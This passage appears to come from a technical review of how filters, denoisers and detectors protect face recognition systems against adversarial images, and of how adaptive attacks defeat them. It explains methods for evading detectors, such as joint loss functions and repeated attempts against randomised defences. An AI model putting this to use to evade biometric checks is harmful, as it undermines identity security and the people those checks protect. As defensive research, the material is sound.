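When measured with FGSM, a model defended by JPEG compression is harder to fool than any undefended model. The change needed to fool it falls from 2.46 under FGSM to 0.75 under C&W, which is within the range for undefended models. The impersonation results follow the same pattern, falling from 2.00 to 0.67. JPEG compression made the weaker attacks fail but did not remove the small changes that fool the model.

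The paper doesn't name the recognition model behind the filters, but if JPEG didn't raise its accuracy, the model was one of the five in the benchmark that score at least 99.6% without a filter. Those five need 1.14 to 1.53 under FGSM and 0.70 to 0.85 under C&W. On that assumption, JPEG raised the FGSM figure by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and left the C&W figure roughly unchanged.

C&W ran for 100 steps, while BIM and MIM ran for only 20, which may explain part of the difference. BIM needed at most about a fifth more than C&W on every undefended or adversarially trained model, but 81% more with JPEG, which is a strong sign that the filter had disrupted BIM's search.

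For dodging, MIM needed a larger change than BIM on all 15 undefended models and all six adversarially trained ones, but a smaller change with JPEG. MIM uses momentum, which averages gradients over several steps. This should help when single gradients are unreliable, as they are when the input passes through a filter that rounds, such as JPEG.

Bit-depth reduction hardly changed any of the results. Its 0.78 under C&W may still overstate the protection, since an attacker who deliberately pushed pixels across the nearest rounding boundaries might need less than that. The paper doesn't explain how the attacks computed gradients through the rounding in either filter.

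When the test limited the largest change to any pixel value, JPEG raised BIM's median perturbation from between 1.06 and 1.78 grey levels without a defence to 2.77. Yang and colleagues did not run C&W in that test because it works poorly under such a limit. The remaining evidence for JPEG therefore comes from FGSM, BIM and MIM, and the results from these attacks overstated its protection in the other test.

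### Randomness that looks like training

Random resizing and padding is the only one of the three filters that still looks effective under C&W. Its figure of 1.86 is close to the 2.06 of PGD training and equal to that of the adversarially trained ArcFace, and its clean accuracy is 99.4%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that it offers nearly the same protection as adversarial training without the loss of accuracy.

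There are two reasons to doubt this. First, under a limit on the largest pixel change, the type of limit used in adversarial training, random resizing reached 4.56 with BIM and PGD training reached 10.34. Second, Yang and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over random draws. If each step used a single draw, the attack followed noisy gradients, and 1.86 is only an upper limit on the change a better attack would need. Repeating the test with 10 and then 100 draws per step would show whether the required change keeps falling.

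Against random resizing, FGSM, which relies on one gradient, needed a perturbation of 8.01 for impersonation, while BIM needed 2.20. On undefended models, FGSM always needed less than twice as much as BIM. The larger gap under random resizing fits the noisy-gradient explanation, although FGSM also needed almost three times as much as BIM on one adversarially trained model.

A success rate against a random defence must also be reported with the number of attempts allowed, because the same file can succeed on one draw and fail on the next. If an impersonation image matches the victim on 30% of draws, a login that allows three attempts accepts it $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%, of the time. Repeated checks make dodging harder. An image that escapes a match on 30% of draws escapes three checks in a row only 2.7% of the time.

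### When the attacker ignores the filter

*StyleAT* placed six filters and DiffPure in front of undefended models and ran grey-box dodging tests. The filters were Gaussian blur, total variation minimisation, JPEG compression, feature squeezing (based on bit-depth reduction), spatial smoothing and random noise.

On ResNet, filters raised robust accuracy by at most 6.0 points against BoundStyle and by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate, as expected if the filters mainly remove DiffPrivate's fine noise. The result was similar on RepVGG, where feature squeezing raised accuracy on LFW under DiffPrivate's largest budget from 38.0% to 69.9%.

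The 6.0-point gain against BoundStyle corresponds to 13 of the 216 LFW pairs. It is also the best result from 48 combinations of filter, budget and dataset, so chance may account for part of this small gain, but it can't account for 31.5 points.

DiffPure gained up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lost up to 6.0 against BoundStyle. *StyleAT* suggests that purification works when the attack's structure resembles what a diffusion model produces and removes. Another possible cause is that DiffPure slightly changes every face it rebuilds, and this further loss of likeness could stop a match if BoundStyle has already pushed the pair close to the threshold. Against DiffPrivate, the benefit of removing noise would outweigh this loss.

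These gains do not show what would happen if the attacker knew the filter. Suppose an attacked photograph has a similarity of 0.25 to its reference, the threshold is 0.30, and a blur raises the score to 0.35. The grey-box attack then fails, but only because the search optimised the unblurred image without accounting for the blur. An informed attacker would keep changing the photograph until the blurred version scored below 0.30. BoundStyle already computes gradients through cropping and alignment, and could do the same through a blur.

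Grey-box and white-box results differed by 39 points for StyleAT's adversarially trained RepVGG under DiffPrivate's largest budget. The gap could be larger for a filter that leaves the model's weaknesses unchanged.

Grey-box tests are still informative for privacy tools because someone who posts an altered photograph can't change it later, while the operator of a face recognition system can try one filter after another on the stored copy. Gains of 30 points or more suggest that DiffPrivate's protection would often fail against such an operator.

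### Impersonation through a filter

*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines filters from the attacker's side. Its privacy tool uses a generative model to make an edit that the user requests, such as adding glasses or lipstick, while shifting the face towards a chosen other identity. Without a defence, the edited faces impersonated the target on average 86.5% of the time on the CelebA-HQ dataset and 75.6% on the LADN dataset, against models the tool had not used when searching for the edit.

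Flux-Guard and other attacks were then tested against bilateral filtering, JPEG compression, median blur and DiffPure. Flux-Guard kept a high success rate under all four and beat the other attacks by large margins. Its loss function includes none of these defences, so an attack that included them might do better still. The result also makes StyleAT's explanation of DiffPure less certain, because Flux-Guard, like DiffPrivate, searches the latent space of a diffusion-type model. An attack designed to transfer between models may depend less on fine noise, which would explain why it survives purification.

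However, the Flux-Guard tests measure impersonation, while StyleAT's measure dodging. When DiffPure destroys some of a face's likeness, it makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, so the same damage improves its results in the Flux-Guard tests and worsens them in StyleAT's.

Flux-Guard's success rate after filtering should also be compared with the rate for filtered photographs that were never attacked, because a filter could remove an attack completely and still leave the matches that occur without it. Wang and colleagues set each model's threshold for a false match rate of 0.01, but unaltered CelebA-HQ photographs matched the target 10.4% of the time on average, and 23.1% of the time on MobileFace.

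### A denoiser trained on attacks

A filter can also learn to remove adversarial noise. MAPE, which Liu and colleagues tested on general images, places a neural network $E$ in front of the classifier. The network estimates this noise and subtracts it from the image, so the classifier receives $x - E(x)$. Training uses attacked images generated with ten classifiers in turn, and a scheduling rule favours switching between classifiers that behave differently.

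In tests, MAPE protected the classifier almost completely. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, PGD cut the undefended classifier's accuracy from 95.8% to 0.02%. With MAPE, accuracy was 95.4% on clean images and 94.4% on attacked ones. The attack images came from the same network that MAPE was protecting, so the attacker apparently knew the model but was unaware of the denoiser. Liu and colleagues call this test black-box and reserve "grey-box" for an attacker who trains separate copies of both the classifier and the defence.

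Other results suggest that the denoiser mainly removes noise similar to what it was trained on. On Mini-ImageNet, a harder dataset, a version trained on attacks from one classifier gave 71.3% accuracy on PGD images from that classifier and 63.6% on images from a classifier not used in training. Training on attacks from ten classifiers nearly eliminated the difference, with accuracies of 71.2% and 70.4%.

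The gap reopened when the attacks came from a transformer, a type of network not used in training. Without a defence, the classifier got 39.7% of the BIM images made on the transformer right, compared with 0.03% of those made on the classifier itself. With MAPE in place, the transformer's images were the stronger attack, with accuracy at 65.4% on them and 71.5% on the others.

In one test, MAPE scored 75.3% on images attacked with FGSM and 74.9% on clean ones. The difference is small, but an attack that took the denoiser into account should not raise the score, since the attacker could submit the clean image instead.

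MAPE's denoiser is an ordinary network with usable gradients, so a white-box attacker can treat it and the classifier as one model and run PGD on both without needing BPDA. The 94.4% and 71.2% figures measure protection against attackers who don't do this.

### Preprocessing as an accidental defence

Every face recognition system already transforms its input, because it has to find, crop and resize the face. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (October 2025), Croft, Du and colleagues measured how much these steps affect attacks. They ran three dodging attacks on 3,000 celebrity photographs with full knowledge of an ArcFace model, then changed the system's face detector or resizing method.

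Attacks succeeded 99–100% of the time when the attacker and the system used the same detector. Using different detectors lowered the success rate, with the largest drop for LowKey, a privacy attack that combines gradient steps with blurring. Its success rate fell from 100% to 22% when the attacker used MediaPipe and the system used OpenCV's detector. Success rates changed little when the two detectors drew similar boxes. Images made with MTCNN crops still worked 98–99% of the time with YOLO or RetinaFace.

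A company that switched from MediaPipe to OpenCV could report a large fall in attack success without making its system more robust. LowKey succeeded 100% of the time again once the attacker also used OpenCV. A comparison of a system with and without a defence has to use the same detector, crop and resizing method.

The attack's success rate with each detector also depends on the match threshold. MTCNN-based LowKey images had an average similarity to their originals of 0.56 with Dlib's crops and 0.39 with OpenCV's, yet the attack succeeded 96% of the time with Dlib and 66% with OpenCV. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector, at a false match rate of 0.05. ArcFace probably produces higher similarity scores for pairs of different people on Dlib's crops, which would raise the threshold there. Some genuine pairs may also have failed to match with Dlib even without an attack.

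Preprocessing can weaken even a white-box attack. The noise slightly moved the box that MTCNN drew, so the new crop overlapped the old one by 93–94%. For LowKey, the similarity between attacked and original photographs rose from −0.58 to −0.30. This made the attack much weaker, but −0.30 is still far below any normal threshold, so most of the images would probably still have escaped a match. An attack with a tighter budget would have a smaller margin below the threshold.

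The resizing method made little difference, except that MIM attacks computed through nearest-neighbour resizing barely changed the match, leaving similarities of 0.87 to 0.99. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one source pixel for each output pixel and ignores the rest. Shrinking a 560-pixel crop to 112 pixels would use only one pixel in 25, and the others would have no gradient. This explains why the images failed when the system resized them differently, but not why similarity was still 0.87 when it used the same method, so something else may have gone wrong in the search.

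Croft and colleagues also applied expectation over transformation to the ordinary pipeline, averaging the attack's loss over nine versions of the preprocessing, five with different detectors and four with different resizing. LowKey's success against OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%. Against the MTCNN crops it originally targeted, similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.17, but the attack still succeeded every time. The nine versions apparently came from a list that included the detectors used in the test, so the attacker needed to know which detectors were possible, but not which one the system used.

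## Detectors

Unlike a filter, which changes every photograph before recognition, a detector leaves the photograph unchanged and decides whether the system should use it. In the tests that introduce them, detectors often catch more than nine in ten attacked images, but those tests mostly use attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. When researchers have optimised an attack against both the detector and the recognition model, most of the protection has usually disappeared.

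### What a detector looks at

The simplest detectors check for unusual pixel values. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors, including one that splits an image into patterns and ranks them by how much they vary across ordinary images. On handwritten digits, attacked images used the least-varying patterns much more than ordinary images did. This difference came from the border of the picture, where pixel values in this collection are almost always zero and the attacks had raised them slightly. The difference disappeared on small colour photographs of objects. The detector had relied on a peculiarity of the digit collection, and an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged.

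Other detectors use activations, the values that a network computes in its inner layers. A detector can be a second network trained to distinguish the activations of attacked images from those of ordinary images, or it can measure how far an image's activations are from those of training images with the same label.

A detector can also run recognition twice and flag the image if the answers differ. Feature squeezing does this with the original photograph and a copy that has fewer colours or a little smoothing. If faint noise caused a wrong answer on the original, recognition may be correct on the copy, which has less of that noise.

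Finally, a detector can look for traces of the process that made the image, such as the fine texture that a generative model leaves. This could help against semantic attacks, but ordinary editing and compression also leave traces, so finding them doesn't prove an attack.

### Passing the detector and fooling the matcher

To succeed against a system with a detector, an image must pass the detector and also produce the wrong match. For attacked pair $i$, let $w_i$ be 1 if the matcher gives the answer the attacker wants, and let $d_i$ be 1 if the detector flags the image. The joint success rate is

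$$A_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(1 - d_i)$$

Suppose 95% of attacked images fool the matcher and the detector flags 80%. If the two outcomes are independent, $0.95 \times 0.20 = 19\%$ of the images fool the matcher and pass the detector. The independence assumption matters little for this fixed set of images. Of every 100 images, 20 pass the detector and only 5 fail to fool the matcher, so between 15% and 20% must do both.

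The calculation breaks down when the attacker makes new images with the detector in mind. Let $q(x')$ be the detector's score, with images above $\kappa$ flagged. A white-box dodging attack can then minimise

$$\max(\tau - D(x', x^r),\, 0) + \lambda \max(q(x') - \kappa,\, 0)$$

within its budget, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the detector. The sum reaches zero only when the image both escapes the match and passes. Such an attack might fool the matcher on 90 of 100 photographs and pass the detector on the same 90, for a joint rate of 90%. Multiplying the two new rates would give 81%, which is too low because the successes coincide.

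An attacker doesn't need the detector's gradients if the system allows several attempts. If each image has a 19% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten images succeeds is $1 - 0.81^{10}$, or 88%.

### The price in genuine users

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is an international standard for testing how well systems detect presentation attacks, such as a mask or a printed photograph held up to the camera. It uses separate measures for the two errors a detector can make. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of a given type that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks. Researchers now use the same measures for altered image files.

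A stricter detector has a lower APCER and a higher BPCER, so either rate alone is easy to reduce to zero. A detector that rejects everyone, for example, has an APCER of 0%. Genuine users also have to pass both the matcher and the detector. If the matcher rejects 1% of them and the detector flags 10% of the rest, the system turns away about 11%.

Many papers report only the detector's accuracy, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags an ordinary image, or useless if it flags most of them. They recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught when the detector flags 1% of ordinary images. The detector's threshold, like the matcher's, has to be set using ordinary photographs.

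### What a rejection means for dodging

An impersonation attack fails if the detector rejects it, because the attacker wanted to get in as someone else. Whether rejection also defeats a dodging attack depends on what the operator does next.

When a detector flags a photograph at a passport office, a clerk might take a new one on the spot, which defeats the attack. If the office instead lets applicants upload another file, the attacker gets another attempt and has learned something about the detector. If an automatic watch-list search discards flagged images, the wanted person is never compared with the list, so the attacker succeeds.

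If rejection counts as a win, the success rate becomes

$$A_{\text{dodge}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(w_i, d_i)$$

Using the figures above and assuming independence, this is $1 - 0.05 \times 0.20 = 99\%$, compared with 19% if rejection counts as a loss. If rejection counts as a success, the detector makes dodging easier, since 95% of attempts succeeded without it. The attacker also no longer needs a subtle attack, because any photograph that triggers the detector is enough.

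The time available for detection also matters. Dabouei and colleagues note that an agency can examine an enrolment photograph for as long as it likes, whereas a surveillance or access-control system has only a short time. But a single altered photograph that gets into the database may protect the attacker for years.

### The AmI detector and its re-evaluation

The best-documented detector for faces is AmI, described in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018). Tao, Ma and colleagues designed it for VGG-Face, a closed-set classifier. They reasoned that a network recognises an ordinary face by features people can name, such as the nose, but labels an attacked face by other features. AmI runs each photograph through the original network and a copy altered to rely more on nameable features, and flags the photograph if their predicted identities differ.

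To find the neurons that respond to noses, Tao and colleagues swapped noses between photographs. They kept the neurons whose values changed more than the median when only the nose changed, and no more than the median when the nose stayed the same and the rest of the face changed. They did the same for the eyes and mouth. The altered network weakens most strong signals from other neurons and strengthens the value $v$ of each selected neuron to

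$$v' = \epsilon v + \big(1 - e^{-(v - \min)/(\beta\sigma)}\big)\,v$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a fixed factor of 1.15, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the selected neurons' values in that layer, and $\min$ is the smallest value. The paper sets $\beta$ to 60, which increases a neuron's value by 18% if it is two standard deviations above the minimum. The increase would be 37% with $\beta = 8$.

Tao and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, with 100 images for each: patches, glasses-shaped patches, FGSM, BIM and three versions of C&W. AmI detected 94% of the attacks on average, ranging from 85% for glasses to 100% for one version of C&W. It also flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs from VGG Face and 8.97% of 1,000 from CelebA, another collection of celebrity faces. Feature squeezing detected 55% of the attacks and flagged 23.32% of the ordinary VGG Face photographs and 28.43% of those from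 CelebA. None of the attacks was designed to evade AmI, and none was geometric.

A few months later, *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) reported that AmI detected 0% of the attacks, although it flags 9.9% of ordinary photographs. The attack picked a wrong identity at random and changed the photograph until the original network assigned that identity with high confidence. It then checked whether the altered network assigned it too and, if not, started again with another identity. The attack succeeded on every face, after a median of 25 attempts.

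Carlini's attack changed no pixel value by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels. Tao and colleagues had told him privately that they intended this limit, although their paper states neither a limit nor what the attacker is assumed to know. Most other work allows changes about three times as large.

Carlini changed both the confidence of the attack and the number of attempts. A high-confidence image lies further past the point where the label changes, so two similar networks are more likely to agree on the wrong name. Because the attacker could keep trying on each face, Carlini's detection rate counted faces, whereas Tao and colleagues counted images. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would correspond to a success rate of about 2.7% per attempt. AmI could therefore have rejected about 97% of the individual images without stopping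 the attacker on any face.

Carlini calls the attack oblivious to the defence because the search for each image does not use AmI. But the choice of which image to use depends on AmI's output, so a real attacker would need a copy of the detector or a system that allows dozens of failed attempts. Carlini notes that an attack using AmI's gradients would probably need far fewer attempts.

### The setting behind the 94%

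AmI's original figures were also hard to reproduce. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, ran the published code on six of the original tests. With $\beta = 60$, detection was far lower than reported. They could match every published figure, but only by choosing a different $\beta$ for each attack. For patches and glasses, the table has one row for each of the two ways of choosing the false identity.

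| Attack | Reported detection | Detection at $\beta = 60$ | $\beta$ that matches the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first identity in the list | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, identity after the correct one | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first identity in the list | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, identity after the correct one | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A deployed detector can't use a different setting for each attack, because its operator doesn't know in advance which attack will be used. The new results also omit the share of ordinary photographs flagged at each setting, so the 9.91% may not correspond to the detection rates in the second column.

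Ma and colleagues also defend AmI, arguing that Carlini tested it only at $\beta = 60$ and showing that $\beta = 5$ catches the images that had escaped detection. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) gives fuller counts for 6,705 images made with Carlini's code. At $\beta = 5$, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that fooled VGG-Face. It also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that VGG-Face still classified correctly.

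Those 5,385 are failed attacks, so the 92% isn't a BPCER, but a detector that flags almost everything, whether or not the attack worked, would probably flag many ordinary photographs too. Another weakness is that the escaped images came from a search against AmI at $\beta = 60$. An attacker facing $\beta = 5$ would repeat the search against that version, and neither paper tests this.

Tao and colleagues reported how many ordinary photographs AmI flagged, so Ma and Ye are not quite fair when they criticise the original evaluation for using only attacked images and overlooking false alarms. Their finding that the results changed with the operating system and deep learning software is more worrying, although it rests on only three or four successful attacks per set-up.

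### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

AmI followed a pattern that Carlini and Wagner had found in 2017 when they tested ten detectors. They first ran their own C&W attack without adapting it to the detectors, and six of the ten were much less effective than their developers had reported. One detector, which uses activations as its input, had caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM on small photographs. Against C&W, the best version they could train caught 81% of attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

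They then designed a new loss for each detector, so that the attack had to fool both the detector and the classifier. Five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The table shows results for three of the detectors on handwritten digits. Without a detector, the attack needed an average Euclidean change of 2.05.

| Detector | Caught when C&W ignored it | Attack success when C&W targeted it | Average change needed |
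|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "attacked" class | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate network that looks at pixels | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| Disagreement between random versions of the classifier | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

The detectors that caught the most attacks designed without knowledge of the detector added the least protection against an attack designed to evade it, which had to change the image only about 10% more. The random detector, which switches off random parts of the network and flags images whose label varies, protected best against this informed attack. On colour photographs, it forced the attack to make a change about five times as large, but viewers still couldn't see it.

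The random detector also shows how easily an adaptive attack can fail because of a poorly chosen function, even when the detector can be beaten. Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and detector into one function, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The function's values varied too widely for the search to balance the attack's goals. They replaced it with a sum of ordinary losses over several fixed random versions of the network, and the attack's success rate rose to 98%.

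None of these experiments used faces. The method carries over to an embedding model, but the size of the extra change might not.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detecting an attack is harder than it looks, and closer in difficulty to recognising the person despite the attack. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that if a detector makes a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon$, one can build from the two a classifier without a detector that is robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$.

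In his definition, the system is robust on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of it. Suppose an attacker submits $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$. The new classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, output its label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search for an image $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and output the label of $x'$.

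The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Whatever it finds has the right label, because

$$\|x - x'\| \le \|x - \hat{x}\| + \|\hat{x} - x'\| \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

and within that distance the system never accepts an image with a wrong label. The search would take far too long on a real network, so nobody would use this classifier. Its value is as a check on claims. If a paper says that its detector gives 90% robust accuracy on small colour photographs at a limit of 8/255, it implies that a classifier could reach 90% at 4/255. The best known result when Tramèr wrote, without extra training data, was about 79%. Of 14 published detectors that he checked this way, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known.

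Those 12 results could still be right, since a detector could in principle be a breakthrough. But the developers had not claimed a breakthrough, and later attacks broke many of the detectors completely. The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it isn't limited to pixel noise. It still allows detectors a real advantage, because a detector may be robust at twice the distance that a classifier can be. Tramèr's definition fits dodging only if a rejection counts as a loss for the attacker.

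### Detectors built for faces

SmartBox, a 2018 benchmark of methods for detecting and mitigating adversarial attacks on face recognition, used attacks that Dabouei and colleagues describe as changing pixel intensities. Their description includes no warps and no attacks aimed at the detectors.

*FaceGuard* (2020) generates varied attacks during training, so its detector doesn't depend on a fixed collection of attacked faces. On six types of attack that were absent from training, its accuracy was 99.81% on LFW, 98.73% on CelebA and 99.35% on FFHQ, another face collection. If half the test images were attacked and the six types were equally common, the detector missed at most 2.3% of any one type on LFW. This is good evidence that it works on new attacks, but not necessarily on attacks designed to evade it. The averages also don't show how well it detects warps.

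*FaceGuard* can also remove the perturbation from a suspicious photograph so that the operator can match the result. Kilany and Mahfouz note that purifying only the flagged images avoids damaging genuine ones. Under attack, ArcFace accepted 34.27% of genuine pairs without a defence and 77.46% with *FaceGuard*, at a false match rate of 0.001. Even with near-perfect detection, more than a fifth of genuine pairs still failed to match, so detecting an attack is much easier than undoing it.

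### The 2025 detection challenge

Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, report a more recent comparison. Teams trained their detectors on faces altered by ten methods and submitted them for a private test. The organisers made the attacks with an ArcFace model that was not part of the evaluation, so no test attack knew the detectors. There were two gradient attacks, one attack that corrupts the most significant bits of pixel values, and one that draws a grid of black lines over the face. None moved facial features, and all altered the image file, so the challenge says nothing about printed glasses or masks in front of a camera. (One of the gradient attacks was also in the training set, although the paper in places calls the whole test set unseen.)

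| Entry | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% |

The winning entry, BioLab-0, is a small network that learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately and adds up the ten scores. BioLab-1 has the same design but a different training time and threshold. The share of attacks it missed was 0.03 percentage points lower than BioLab-0's, but it flagged almost five times as many genuine photographs. SaeidUCC's detector had the lowest BPCER, the share of genuine photographs flagged as attacks, apparently because it accepted every image, including the attacks.

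The ranking also used the F1 score, which depends on how common attacks are. The published scores imply that the test had roughly two clean images for every attacked one. At that ratio, about 94% of the images that BioLab-0 flagged were attacks. At a border gate with one attack per 1,000 genuine travellers, it would flag about 35 genuine travellers for each attack it caught, so about 3% of the images it flagged would be attacks.

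The challenge tested matchers in a separate track, so it doesn't report how often an attacked image got past both a detector and a matcher. If both tracks used the same attacked images, at most 0.19% of them could have passed the winning detector and fooled a matcher. It would still be a poor assumption that the two outcomes are independent, because the grid of lines was the hardest attack for the detectors and also dodged the best matcher 71% of the time, compared with 14% for one of the gradient attacks.

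Team-Roma's detector ranked a random attacked image above a random clean one 99% of the time overall, but only 77% of the time when the attack was the grid. This suggests that detectors trained mostly on noise may miss other kinds of change.

### Are warped faces hard to detect?

Dabouei and colleagues say that their landmark attacks produce faces that are "extremely hard" to detect, because a warped face still looks like a natural photograph. But they tested the attacks only against three versions of adversarial training, none of which contains a detector. The success rate in those tests measures how often the defended classifier named the wrong person, not how often a detector would have flagged the photograph.

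Their argument is plausible for some detectors. Blurring a warped photograph doesn't move the nose back, so the face recognition model would probably give the same wrong answer before and after filtering, and feature squeezing would detect no disagreement. AmI might also miss these attacks, because it relies on the nose, eyes and mouth, which the attacks move.

A detector that looks for traces of warping in the image might do better, because warping resamples the pixels and stretches some areas more than others, whereas ordinary resizing scales the whole image evenly. GFLM also changes the proportions of the face, but these may stay within the range of real faces.

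A fair test would compare GFLM faces with ordinary photographs and with photographs randomly warped by the same amount. If the detector flagged both kinds of warp equally often, it would be responding to the resampling. The test would also have to rerun the attack with the detector's score in its loss, since a small change to the warp might be enough to evade detection.
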